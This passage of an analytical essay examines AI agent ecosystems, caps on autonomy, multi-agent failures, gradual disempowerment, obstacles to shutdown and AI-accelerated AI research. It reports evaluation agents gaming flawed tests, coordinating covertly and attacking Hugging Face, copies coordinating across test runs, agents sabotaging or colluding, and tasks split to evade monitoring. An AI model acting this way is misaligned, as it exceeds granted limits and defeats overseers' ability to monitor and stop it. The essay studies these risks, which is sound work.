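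Capping autonomy also means giving up some benefits. A person with bad acne and no doctor nearby gains much more from an AI that can prescribe than from one that suggests a cream she can't buy. Feng and colleagues add that a user's involvement can make the result worse when the task is too complicated for her to follow. Supporters of tool AI reply that many of the largest benefits come from knowledge, which an AI can provide without the power to act. The mathematical results of 2026 support them. An AI that finds a proof has done nearly all of the valuable work, and people or programs can check the proof before anyone relies on it. For a driverless taxi, by contrast, nearly all of the benefit comes from not needing a driver. A cap would therefore sacrifice very little of the benefit in mathematics but a great deal of it in transport, so a single level for all AI would be a poor policy.

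### Conditions for a lasting cap

A cap is more likely to last if it applies to specific consequential actions, such as moving large sums or prescribing dangerous drugs, because it then rarely interferes with ordinary work and people have less reason to get around it. Outsiders also need to be able to check that it is in force. A bank can enforce a payment limit regardless of what the agent's software does. An instruction in the agent's prompt works only as long as the agent follows it and nobody edits it.

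The cap also has to bind competitors. Within one country, law and liability can do this, as they do for prescriptions. Between countries it would take treaties and inspections, and so far no treaty sets a general limit on AI autonomy. Caps on AI in medicine or hiring can last without a treaty, because a hospital in Utah doesn't lose its patients to a less careful hospital abroad. Caps on military AI or AI research probably need one, since a country that adopted them alone could fall behind.

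A lasting cap needs a rule for tightening as well as one for loosening. The stages in Utah depend on the number of patients, which only increases. A better rule would also set the number of serious mistakes after which physicians must again approve every prescription, and the clinic would need enough physicians to do that work.

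## Ecosystems of interdependent agents

The owner of the bicycle company can limit her own purchasing agent but has no control over the agents it deals with. Suppose her suppliers put agents in charge of sales. Her agent requests prices for 60 sets of brake pads from three of these agents, negotiates delivery and places the order within a minute. If it can't work out a part number, it can usually get the number from the supplier's agent.

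This saves her time, but the suppliers no longer need many people to answer the phone, so ordering without an agent gets harder every year. Takahashi expects something similar almost everywhere. The last two premises of his argument are that autonomous agents will spread to nearly every domain of society and that they will become too interdependent for anyone to switch off in practice.

### From AI services to agent economies

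Takahashi credits Hiroshi Yamakawa with the point that a network of agents could behave unpredictably as a whole. Yamakawa's *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019) describes a society of AI agents that is robust because it is spread over many places. The agents share common goals, but each also pursues local aims so that it can adapt quickly to its surroundings. This makes some conflict between them inevitable, and Yamakawa proposes a system for managing their goals to keep the conflict under control.

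Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, also from 2019, requires much less of each agent. Each is a service that does one bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design. Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating many such services than from a single all-purpose agent.

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) surveyed people interested in AI risk about 47 possible features of the future, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. An "AI ecology" of distributed agents, modelled closely on Drexler's idea, scored 66 out of 100 for likelihood, compared with 51 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Respondents also thought it more likely that advanced AI would spread among several powers (66) than that it would stay in one place (38).

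Respondents rated each option separately, and the scores for the four AI capability options add up to 206, so they are not a forecast. The survey also included people with only a basic knowledge of AI safety, whose answers varied widely. The survey is mainly of historical interest, as a sign that by 2022 many people in the field already took the ecosystem idea seriously. They also considered it fairly harmless, rating its impact at 32, compared with 74 for AGI.

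In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind developed the idea in two papers. One of them, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes markets in which AI agents trade with one another. These markets can be planned or emerge by themselves, and can be more or less sealed off from the human economy. The researchers think the current path leads to an unplanned market that is wide open to the human economy. In one of their examples, two people's agents want to book the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way, and the other pays it compensation that it can spend on something its own user cares about more. These agents need considerable autonomy, since they decide what their users will give up and at what price.

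*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that AGI, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall well short of it. For a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth divides up the work and writes the summary. People could be part of the patchwork too. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, the paper would still count the group as AGI in a weaker sense. Andon Labs' San Francisco boutique, where an AI runs the business and people fill the shelves, already has this division of labour on a very small scale.

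| Idea | What one agent does by itself | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Yamakawa's society of agents | Pursues local aims within shared goals | Steady operation across many places |
| Drexler's AI services | Completes a bounded task on request | Superintelligent abilities across many fields |
| Agent economies | Bargains, buys and sells for its user | Trade too fast for people to follow |
| Patchwork AGI | Does part of a task and passes on the rest | The full range of human abilities |

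Many limited agents might therefore be enough to form an ecosystem, provided they can find one another and pass work along. They don't each need to be able to run a company.

### How a group gains autonomy

A group can need less human help than any of its members because agents can help each other. The bicycle company's agent is allowed to place 70 orders a month alone, but it still asks the owner for help with 15 of them. If suppliers' agents can provide the missing price or part number for 12 of those, she only has to help with three. Her agent is no more capable than before and still needs help 15 times a month, but the number of orders completed without human help rises from 55 to 67.

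A group of agents can also work for longer than any one of its members. It can keep going for weeks if each agent works for an hour and leaves good notes for the next. A group can also combine permissions that nobody meant to combine. For example, the owner might let one agent read customers' addresses and another send messages, but let neither do both. If the first can pass the addresses to the second, together they can contact every customer.

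These effects make it risky to judge a group by testing its members one at a time. For example, an agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, but *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. This might happen with agents that handle purchasing if each one stops when the owner tells it to, but first passes its unfinished orders to another agent, as a conscientious employee would. The orders could then go out even after the owner had stopped every agent once.

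Groups of agents are not always more capable than single agents, though. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that showed which was right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic also had teams of agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours, and all the games were bad, even when the researchers assigned roles or appointed one agent as chief executive.

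A group of agents can be highly autonomous and still do poor work. Agents that consult only each other will interrupt people less, but they may also agree on a mistake that a person would have caught.

### A proof and a break-in

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that took experts months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check step by step. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

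Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that split each statement into smaller ones and showed which were ready to work on. The group's autonomy depended on this shared record as well as on the agents' skill.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt without the platform or a researcher to steer it. A team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, organised its work through an ordinary database and finished in 28.7 hours. Its proof was a seventh as long as the original. The agents had a head start, since Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the first project.

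The Fermat project shows that a group of agents can do a huge amount of work with almost no human help, but it is much weaker evidence that a group can decide what to do. People chose the theorem, set the milestones and put one agent in charge, and a program could reject any faulty step. If the bicycle company's agents spent 28 hours reorganising its purchasing, no program could check whether they had done it well.

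In July 2026, another large group of agents organised itself without permission. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Flaws in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and as these agents looked for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board within about five days. Around 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

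The agents organised themselves in a way that nobody had designed. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

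The agents exercised far more autonomy than OpenAI had granted them, but they were still trying to get a passing score, and the attack grew out of that effort. The incident is therefore good evidence that a group of agents can choose its own methods, divide up the work and recruit members, but weaker evidence that it will develop goals unrelated to its instructions.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered only part of the incident, and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records. The conditions were also unusual. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for these evaluations and used models less inclined to refuse cybersecurity work. Agents in an ordinary product would face more safeguards.

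OpenAI wasn't the only company affected. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. AI companies can no longer guarantee that groups of agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### Watching 1,000 agents

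Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each act once a minute, for a total of 60,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who takes 10 seconds per action can check 360 an hour, so checking every action would require about 167 reviewers working without breaks. If the agents worked around the clock and the reviewers in eight-hour shifts, the company would need about 500 reviewers, or one for every two agents, and it would probably be cheaper to have people do some of the agents' work themselves.

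People could not read all the output afterwards either. The second Fermat team produced about two billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. If a token is roughly three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 working years to read it all.

In that experiment, Anthropic had software check every command and file edit before it ran, and a second system separately reviewed the team's actions. Filtering like this makes human review manageable. If a filter passed 99% of the 60,000 actions, two reviewers could handle the remaining 600. But if one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 89% of those, the rate Anthropic's automated check achieved in its test with planted commands, about 16 dangerous actions would still get through every day.

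Another approach is to let agents work freely inside a sealed environment and check only what leaves it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that people verify agents' code, payments and messages before these affect the outside world. If only 300 of the 60,000 actions an hour crossed the boundary, one person could check them all. This suits a mathematical proof, where only the result has to leave, much better than purchasing, where nearly every useful action is a message or a payment to someone outside. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect real-time human oversight of agent markets to be impossible in many cases.

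Checking actions one by one also misses harm that arises from their combination. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers divided the work among Claude agents so that each task looked harmless, which is why Anthropic's monitoring failed. The owner of the bicycle company could make a similar mistake by approving nine small orders without noticing that together they emptied the company's account.

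AI monitors could follow many agents at once, but they may share the agents' blind spots. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the same project, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. Copies that think so much alike will tend to make the same mistakes, and a monitor built on the same model may well approve those mistakes. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models.

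### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. If the company had a second agent that scheduled repairs, both might notice the shortage of brake pads and each order 60 sets. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in two. Each had learned a good rule, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

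Conflict happens when agents have different goals and end up with a worse result than one they could have agreed on. During a shortage, for example, shops' agents might each reserve chains from every supplier and cancel most of the reservations later. Suppliers would be left with unsold chains while some shops had none. In a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models had to share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

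Anthropic observed a more aggressive conflict when it had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but in some of these one agent locked the others out before the truce. Better models may therefore be better at reaching a truce, but they can also do damage faster before they reach one.

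Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Anthropic put between three and eight selling agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

This may be the hardest failure for the bicycle company to notice. If the suppliers' agents all kept the price of a set of brake pads €4 above the competitive level, an order of 60 sets would cost €240 too much. The owner could read every order and find nothing wrong, because her agent had chosen the cheapest offer. A competition authority that could compare prices across the whole market would be much more likely to notice the overcharge.

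Agents can also cause trouble when their goals don't conflict. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Fast trading programs probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the real economy. The danger grows with the number of connections between agents. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that interactions between agents could create dependencies that are hard to understand.

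### Will agents spread to every domain?

So far, agents have spread much further in programming than in any other field. Anthropic wrote in August that true multi-agent systems were still at an early stage. Agents work well with other agents when they can use them like tools, making a clear request and getting a clear answer, but they struggle to work with independent colleagues over a long period.

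The cost of connecting agents may matter as much as their ability. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) compares AI to electricity, which raised productivity only after companies had spent heavily on reorganising. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them remains expensive, but adoption could speed up suddenly if common standards lower the cost.

Shared standards could let agents spread quickly through ordinary trade even if the models stopped improving. If 1,000 bicycle shops each wanted to connect to the same 50 suppliers, and every connection needed its own software, they would need 50,000 links. With a shared standard, each shop and supplier would connect once, for a total of 1,050. Developers already have such standards, including the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and the Agent2Agent protocol for connecting agents to each other.

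Whether Takahashi's premise holds depends on what it means for agents to reach a domain. Agents will probably do some work in almost every domain, since nearly every organisation buys supplies, sends invoices and schedules staff. The claim that they will do most of the work in each domain is much stronger. A hospital could leave its purchasing to agents while doctors made every medical decision, and a court could use agents to schedule hearings but not to decide cases. To do most of the work, agents would also have to get better at tasks where there is no known answer to check against, and be allowed to work in fields where mistakes are serious.

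But even the weaker version could create a good deal of dependence. For example, a hospital whose doctors make every decision still cannot treat patients if nobody knows how to order its drugs.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no agent rebelled. It observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has long gone to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a strong reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content.

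If AI took over most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people's interests. Wages would shrink as a share of income, so people's spending would have less influence on what companies produced. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens. These losses would reinforce each other, since companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them grow richer. People might end up wealthy but with little say in decisions, or, in a harsher version of this future, AI might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

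Competition drives the process, much as it pressures the owner of the bicycle company to let her agent act without her approval. Her agent could obey her perfectly throughout, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems do what their users want isn't enough.

One reply is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that would slow it. Societies react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so strikes, bans and political movements could change the outcome long before people lost their influence. Jedlička quotes a historian who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Different countries would also adopt AI at different speeds.

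This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which the decline is smooth. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that pressure in one area spreads to the others, so that voters who wanted to protect jobs, for instance, would face companies with ever more money for lobbying. Resistance also works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike by workers whom AI could replace within a day would achieve little. Jedlička's argument is therefore a reason to think an early conflict over AI is more likely, but it gives little reason to think people would win a late one.

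Another reply is that people could keep their influence through ownership. If citizens owned shares in AI companies, or the state distributed the profits, people could keep spending without wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could preserve people's wealth for some time, but doubt that it would preserve their role in decisions, because owners who cannot follow what their agents do have little control over them. That seems right for very complex decisions but too pessimistic for simpler ones. The owner of the bicycle company can decide to sell children's bicycles without understanding how her agent bargains.

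The argument also depends on AI becoming a better alternative to people in almost every role. If AI did most purchasing and programming but little nursing, building or teaching, workers would keep considerable bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect people to lose influence if AI does nearly all work, but it is much less clear how much influence people would lose if they still did a substantial share of it.

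### What it would take to switch agents off

Takahashi's comparison of an AI ecosystem to the power grid and the internet is useful, but it also shows that "cannot be switched off" is too strong. In 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access in the country for several days, at great cost. Whether people could switch off an ecosystem of agents likewise depends on technical, economic and political obstacles, which call for different remedies.

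The technical obstacles mostly involve finding the agents. A company can stop any program on its own computers if it knows the program is there. But OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It therefore had no reason to shut them down. Anderson recounts that OpenAI also cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had already pointed out that if an agent started copies or helpers elsewhere, these might keep running after someone had shut down the original. Anyone can also run a downloadable model on their own computers, where the developer cannot shut it down.

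Better records would remove much of this difficulty. If every agent had an identity, a known owner and a list of the helpers it had started, an operator could trace and stop a whole group. Emergency stops can also be automatic, so that nobody has to react within seconds. After the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares when prices moved too sharply, and agent markets could have similar rules.

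The economic obstacle to turning the agents off is what people lose while they are off. If the owner of the bicycle company took 15 minutes to place each order herself, her 100 monthly orders would take 25 hours. That would be a nuisance, but her company would survive. Her position would be much worse if her suppliers no longer had anyone who could take an order. Suppose a supplier keeps a telephone desk only while at least 50 shops use it. Each shop that switches to an agent brings the desk closer to closing, and once it closes, the remaining shops have to switch as well. After that, the shops could only go back together, and the supplier would need weeks to hire and train people.

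Dependence can therefore build up even though every decision is sensible and reversible at the time. This part of Takahashi's premise seems the most convincing. It applies to agents with modest abilities as much as to very intelligent ones, and it doesn't require them to resist. How soon the loss of its agents would hurt an organization will vary. A company might manage without its coding agents for a month by delaying new features, whereas a supermarket chain could have empty shelves within days if its ordering stopped.

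Shutting down the whole network is politically difficult because nobody has authority over all of it. A company can stop its own agents and a government can order the companies in its territory to do so, but neither can make everyone else follow. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, makes a similar point that everyone's choices together determine how open agent markets are to the human economy, but no single actor controls that openness. Those who profit from agents would oppose a shutdown, and a state would be reluctant to turn off military agents while its rivals kept theirs. However, Jedlička's argument about public reactions implies that a serious accident could change this quickly.

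If agents did much of the economy's work, these obstacles would probably prevent people from switching them all off at once for good. People could still stop a particular group of agents, pause a market for an hour or withdraw agents from one industry over a few years. Most emergencies would require one of these smaller shutdowns, and organisations can prepare for them. The owner could place all her orders by telephone for one day every three months, to keep her staff in practice and find out which suppliers still answer the phone.

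## Whether AI that improves AI leads to rivals or one winner

Agents that nobody can easily switch off might still keep one another in check, as long as none of them gets too far ahead. The bicycle company's purchasing agent is unlikely to get that far ahead, because it can keep better notes on suppliers but can't design a better language model to run on. An agent that could design one might use its successor to design the next, and its owner might get far ahead of everyone else.

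The outcome (an ecosystem, a multipolar world or a singleton) therefore depends on whether AI can improve AI autonomously, and on whether the leader then gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Besides the constraint on autonomy, Takahashi lists five others that could prevent such a lead. A single agent would have to overcome or avoid all of them to win.

### Designs, energy and factories

Self-improvement is constrained by whether an agent can design a better agent than itself without using more computing power. Takahashi considers this an engineering problem that depends on how cleanly the design divides into parts. Suppose an agent has ten parts, with ten possible versions of each. If every part affects every other, there are 10 billion combinations to search, but if the agent can improve each part separately, it needs only 100 tests. Nobody knows whether a human-level mind divides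 this neatly. Progress also depends on how long it takes to test each change, which for a language model can require an expensive training run.

Thermodynamic efficiency limits how much computing an agent can get out of its energy supply. Takahashi puts the energy of one switching in a modern computer at about 10,000 times the Landauer limit, but his own figures give a smaller ratio:

10⁻¹⁷ J ÷ (2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 3,500

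That leaves room for almost 12 doublings of efficiency. Even without them, the limit isn't very restrictive. If a 10-bit arithmetic operation also took 3,500 times its minimum energy of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, a machine that did a million times as many calculations per second as Takahashi's estimate for the brain would need about 3.5 megawatts. Real chips use far more, partly because moving data takes energy. The same physics applies to every rival, so the limit might stop all of them at a similar level and would hardly help one get ahead. Reversible computers, which don't erase information, could avoid the limit altogether.

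Renewing physical infrastructure is slower than rewriting software, because better chips may need new materials and factories. Takahashi points out that experiments take as long as the physical process they study. Simulations of unfamiliar materials usually take even longer, since they have to model matter in finer detail than the effect being studied. If a new chip material needs nine months of design and three months of tests, an AI that did the design instantly would make the project only four times as fast. Rivals could use those three months to catch up. The time experiments take seems the most important physical constraint, although it does little to slow an agent that improves only its software.

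### What better prediction is worth

The constraint on relative advantage concerns agents that control roughly equal resources. Takahashi expects such agents to compete mainly by predicting each other's actions. A useful prediction has to reach further ahead than the rival's reaction time plus the communication delay between them.

Suppose that for each further day an agent predicts, it has to consider ten times as many possible courses of events. Its computing power C then limits the number of days n it can predict:

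C = k × 10ⁿ, so n = log₁₀(C/k)

The constant k depends on the problem. Ten times the computing power gives one more day, whether the agent starts with a small computer or a huge one. Takahashi therefore thinks that a slight lead in computing power would not let one agent dominate, and that an agent would need exponentially more computing power to be sure of staying ahead.

But he also says that for many problems the work grows only polynomially, for instance with the cube of the number of days. The number of days an agent can see ahead then grows with the cube root of the work it can do, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. The table shows how far two agents could see if both started at 10 days.

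| Computing power | Work grows tenfold per day | Work grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 11 days | 22 days |
| 1,000 times as much | 13 days | 100 days |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 16 days | 1,000 days |

The logarithm is therefore a good reason to doubt that a small lead wins in chaotic, uncertain surroundings, but a logarithmic gain can be enough elsewhere. A chess program that looks only a move or two deeper than its opponent usually wins, because chess has no noise and the loser can't get outside help. A small lead is less decisive in business. If a rival shop foresees a shortage of chains one day sooner, it gets the supplier's last box, and the bicycle company loses some sales that week.

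Takahashi's exception for a lucky agent still applies, so how fast a lead can grow may matter more than its initial size.

### The speed of light

An agent spread over a large area has to wait for signals to travel between its parts. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the far side and back, and signals in optical fibre take about 0.2 seconds. Takahashi compares these delays with the brain's response time of roughly 0.1 seconds. An agent in a single building could respond far faster than one that had to wait for computers on several continents, but it would have fewer computers to use.

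The agent could instead place copies of itself around the world and let each act locally. Takahashi cites two theorems about why such copies are hard to keep in agreement. One implies that when the network breaks, a system must either stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. Two copies of a sales agent that lost contact might each sell the last frame in the warehouse. The other implies that a single failed process can make it impossible to guarantee agreement in a finite time, although in practice systems can often wait for the failure to pass.

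This constraint matters for fast contests such as trading or cyberattacks. It offers little protection against slower kinds of dominance, because a delay of a fifth of a second would hardly hinder an agent that planned to buy up most of the world's chips over two years.

### Faster research at Anthropic

Until 2026 there was little direct evidence that AI could speed up its own development. From August to October that year, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates, which come from an index that combines many benchmarks.

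| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The main estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Using the estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models, the figure for AI alone is only about 1.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

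Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published the rising benchmark scores behind the 1.9 but much less of the evidence for the 80%, as 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) explains. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement more credible, but readers still lack the data to check it fully.

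A twofold speed-up would mean that AI helps researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If better algorithms normally provide 60% of progress, and growth in computing power stays the same, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve about 2.7 times as fast:

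0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the work. Researchers would then need to work about seven times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

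Anthropic's code output gives a lower estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) of METR argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling researchers' speed would raise the overall pace by only about 25%.

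METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. One researcher said that coding an idea and getting the experiment to run used to take a day or two, and that AI made it worth trying more ideas. Other researchers give agents as many as ten ideas at a time. AI has sped up research while people still choose most of what to try, so faster research is weak evidence that AI can do research alone.

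### Google's two accounts

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. AI agents wrote most of the company's production code and fixed bugs, but people still had to review code changes before submission, according to a passage of the report quoted in 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026).

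In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said in October that researchers and models were building the next version together, 凤凰网 reported.

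These statements can all be true. If AI doubled the speed of Google's researchers, the 25% gain in overall progress could easily be too small to detect in noisy benchmark scores. AI might also be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, such as ideas getting harder to find, and it would then be a major factor even though the total pace stayed the same. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about a later period, and partly about faster releases. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

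Much also depends on what "self-improvement" means. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. An AI that writes code for a researcher to review helps build its successor but has little autonomy. The safety report and the interview may also differ in emphasis because a safety report has to assess a danger, while an interview is a chance to impress investors and recruits. Google's October finding is still useful evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up its progress.

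### The path in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes what might happen if the loop ran on its own. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. During 2027 its AI automates all coding, then directs the research, and then becomes superintelligent. China steals one of the models early that year, which keeps the leading Chinese company within a few months of OpenBrain. In one ending, people slow down AI development and regain control. In the other, the American and Chinese AIs agree to cooperate at humanity's expense.

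The AI 2027 forecasts have changed several times. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

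METR's assessment led to a much larger revision in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They reason that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that the original scenario reaches only around April 2027.

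The revised forecast is fragile. It relies heavily on METR's guess of 80%, and if AI's contribution is nearer to 1.3 times, the argument that the world is ahead of the scenario largely disappears. In the forecasters' own model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance, so either the model was badly wrong or the 1.7 is too high. The predicted arrival of the superhuman researcher also ranges from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. Some methods extend recent trends, and a trend in scores on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to the judgement needed to choose a research direction.

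Even a superhuman AI researcher would not guarantee runaway growth. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to develop a successor that works twice as fast. If every improvement is equally hard, the next takes six months, the one after that three, and the whole series finishes within two years. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, every round takes 12 months and progress does not accelerate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

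### AI as a normal technology

Experts disagreed about the loop well before METR's assessment. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts saw the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the sceptical view of AI's wider impact in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Faster research directly speeds up only the invention of methods. Similarly, better motors alone would not have made factories reorganise around electricity much sooner.

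Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI gains power over a hospital or a bank only if people give it access, and they can supervise it in many ways between approving every action and leaving it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* partly about what AI will be able to do unaided and partly about how much autonomy companies will grant it. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will soon be able to run the whole research process. In its scenario, OpenBrain lets its AI make more and more of the decisions because of competition with China. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most companies to keep control, because systems nobody can control are bad for business and the law often requires supervision. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, members of both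 groups agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon.

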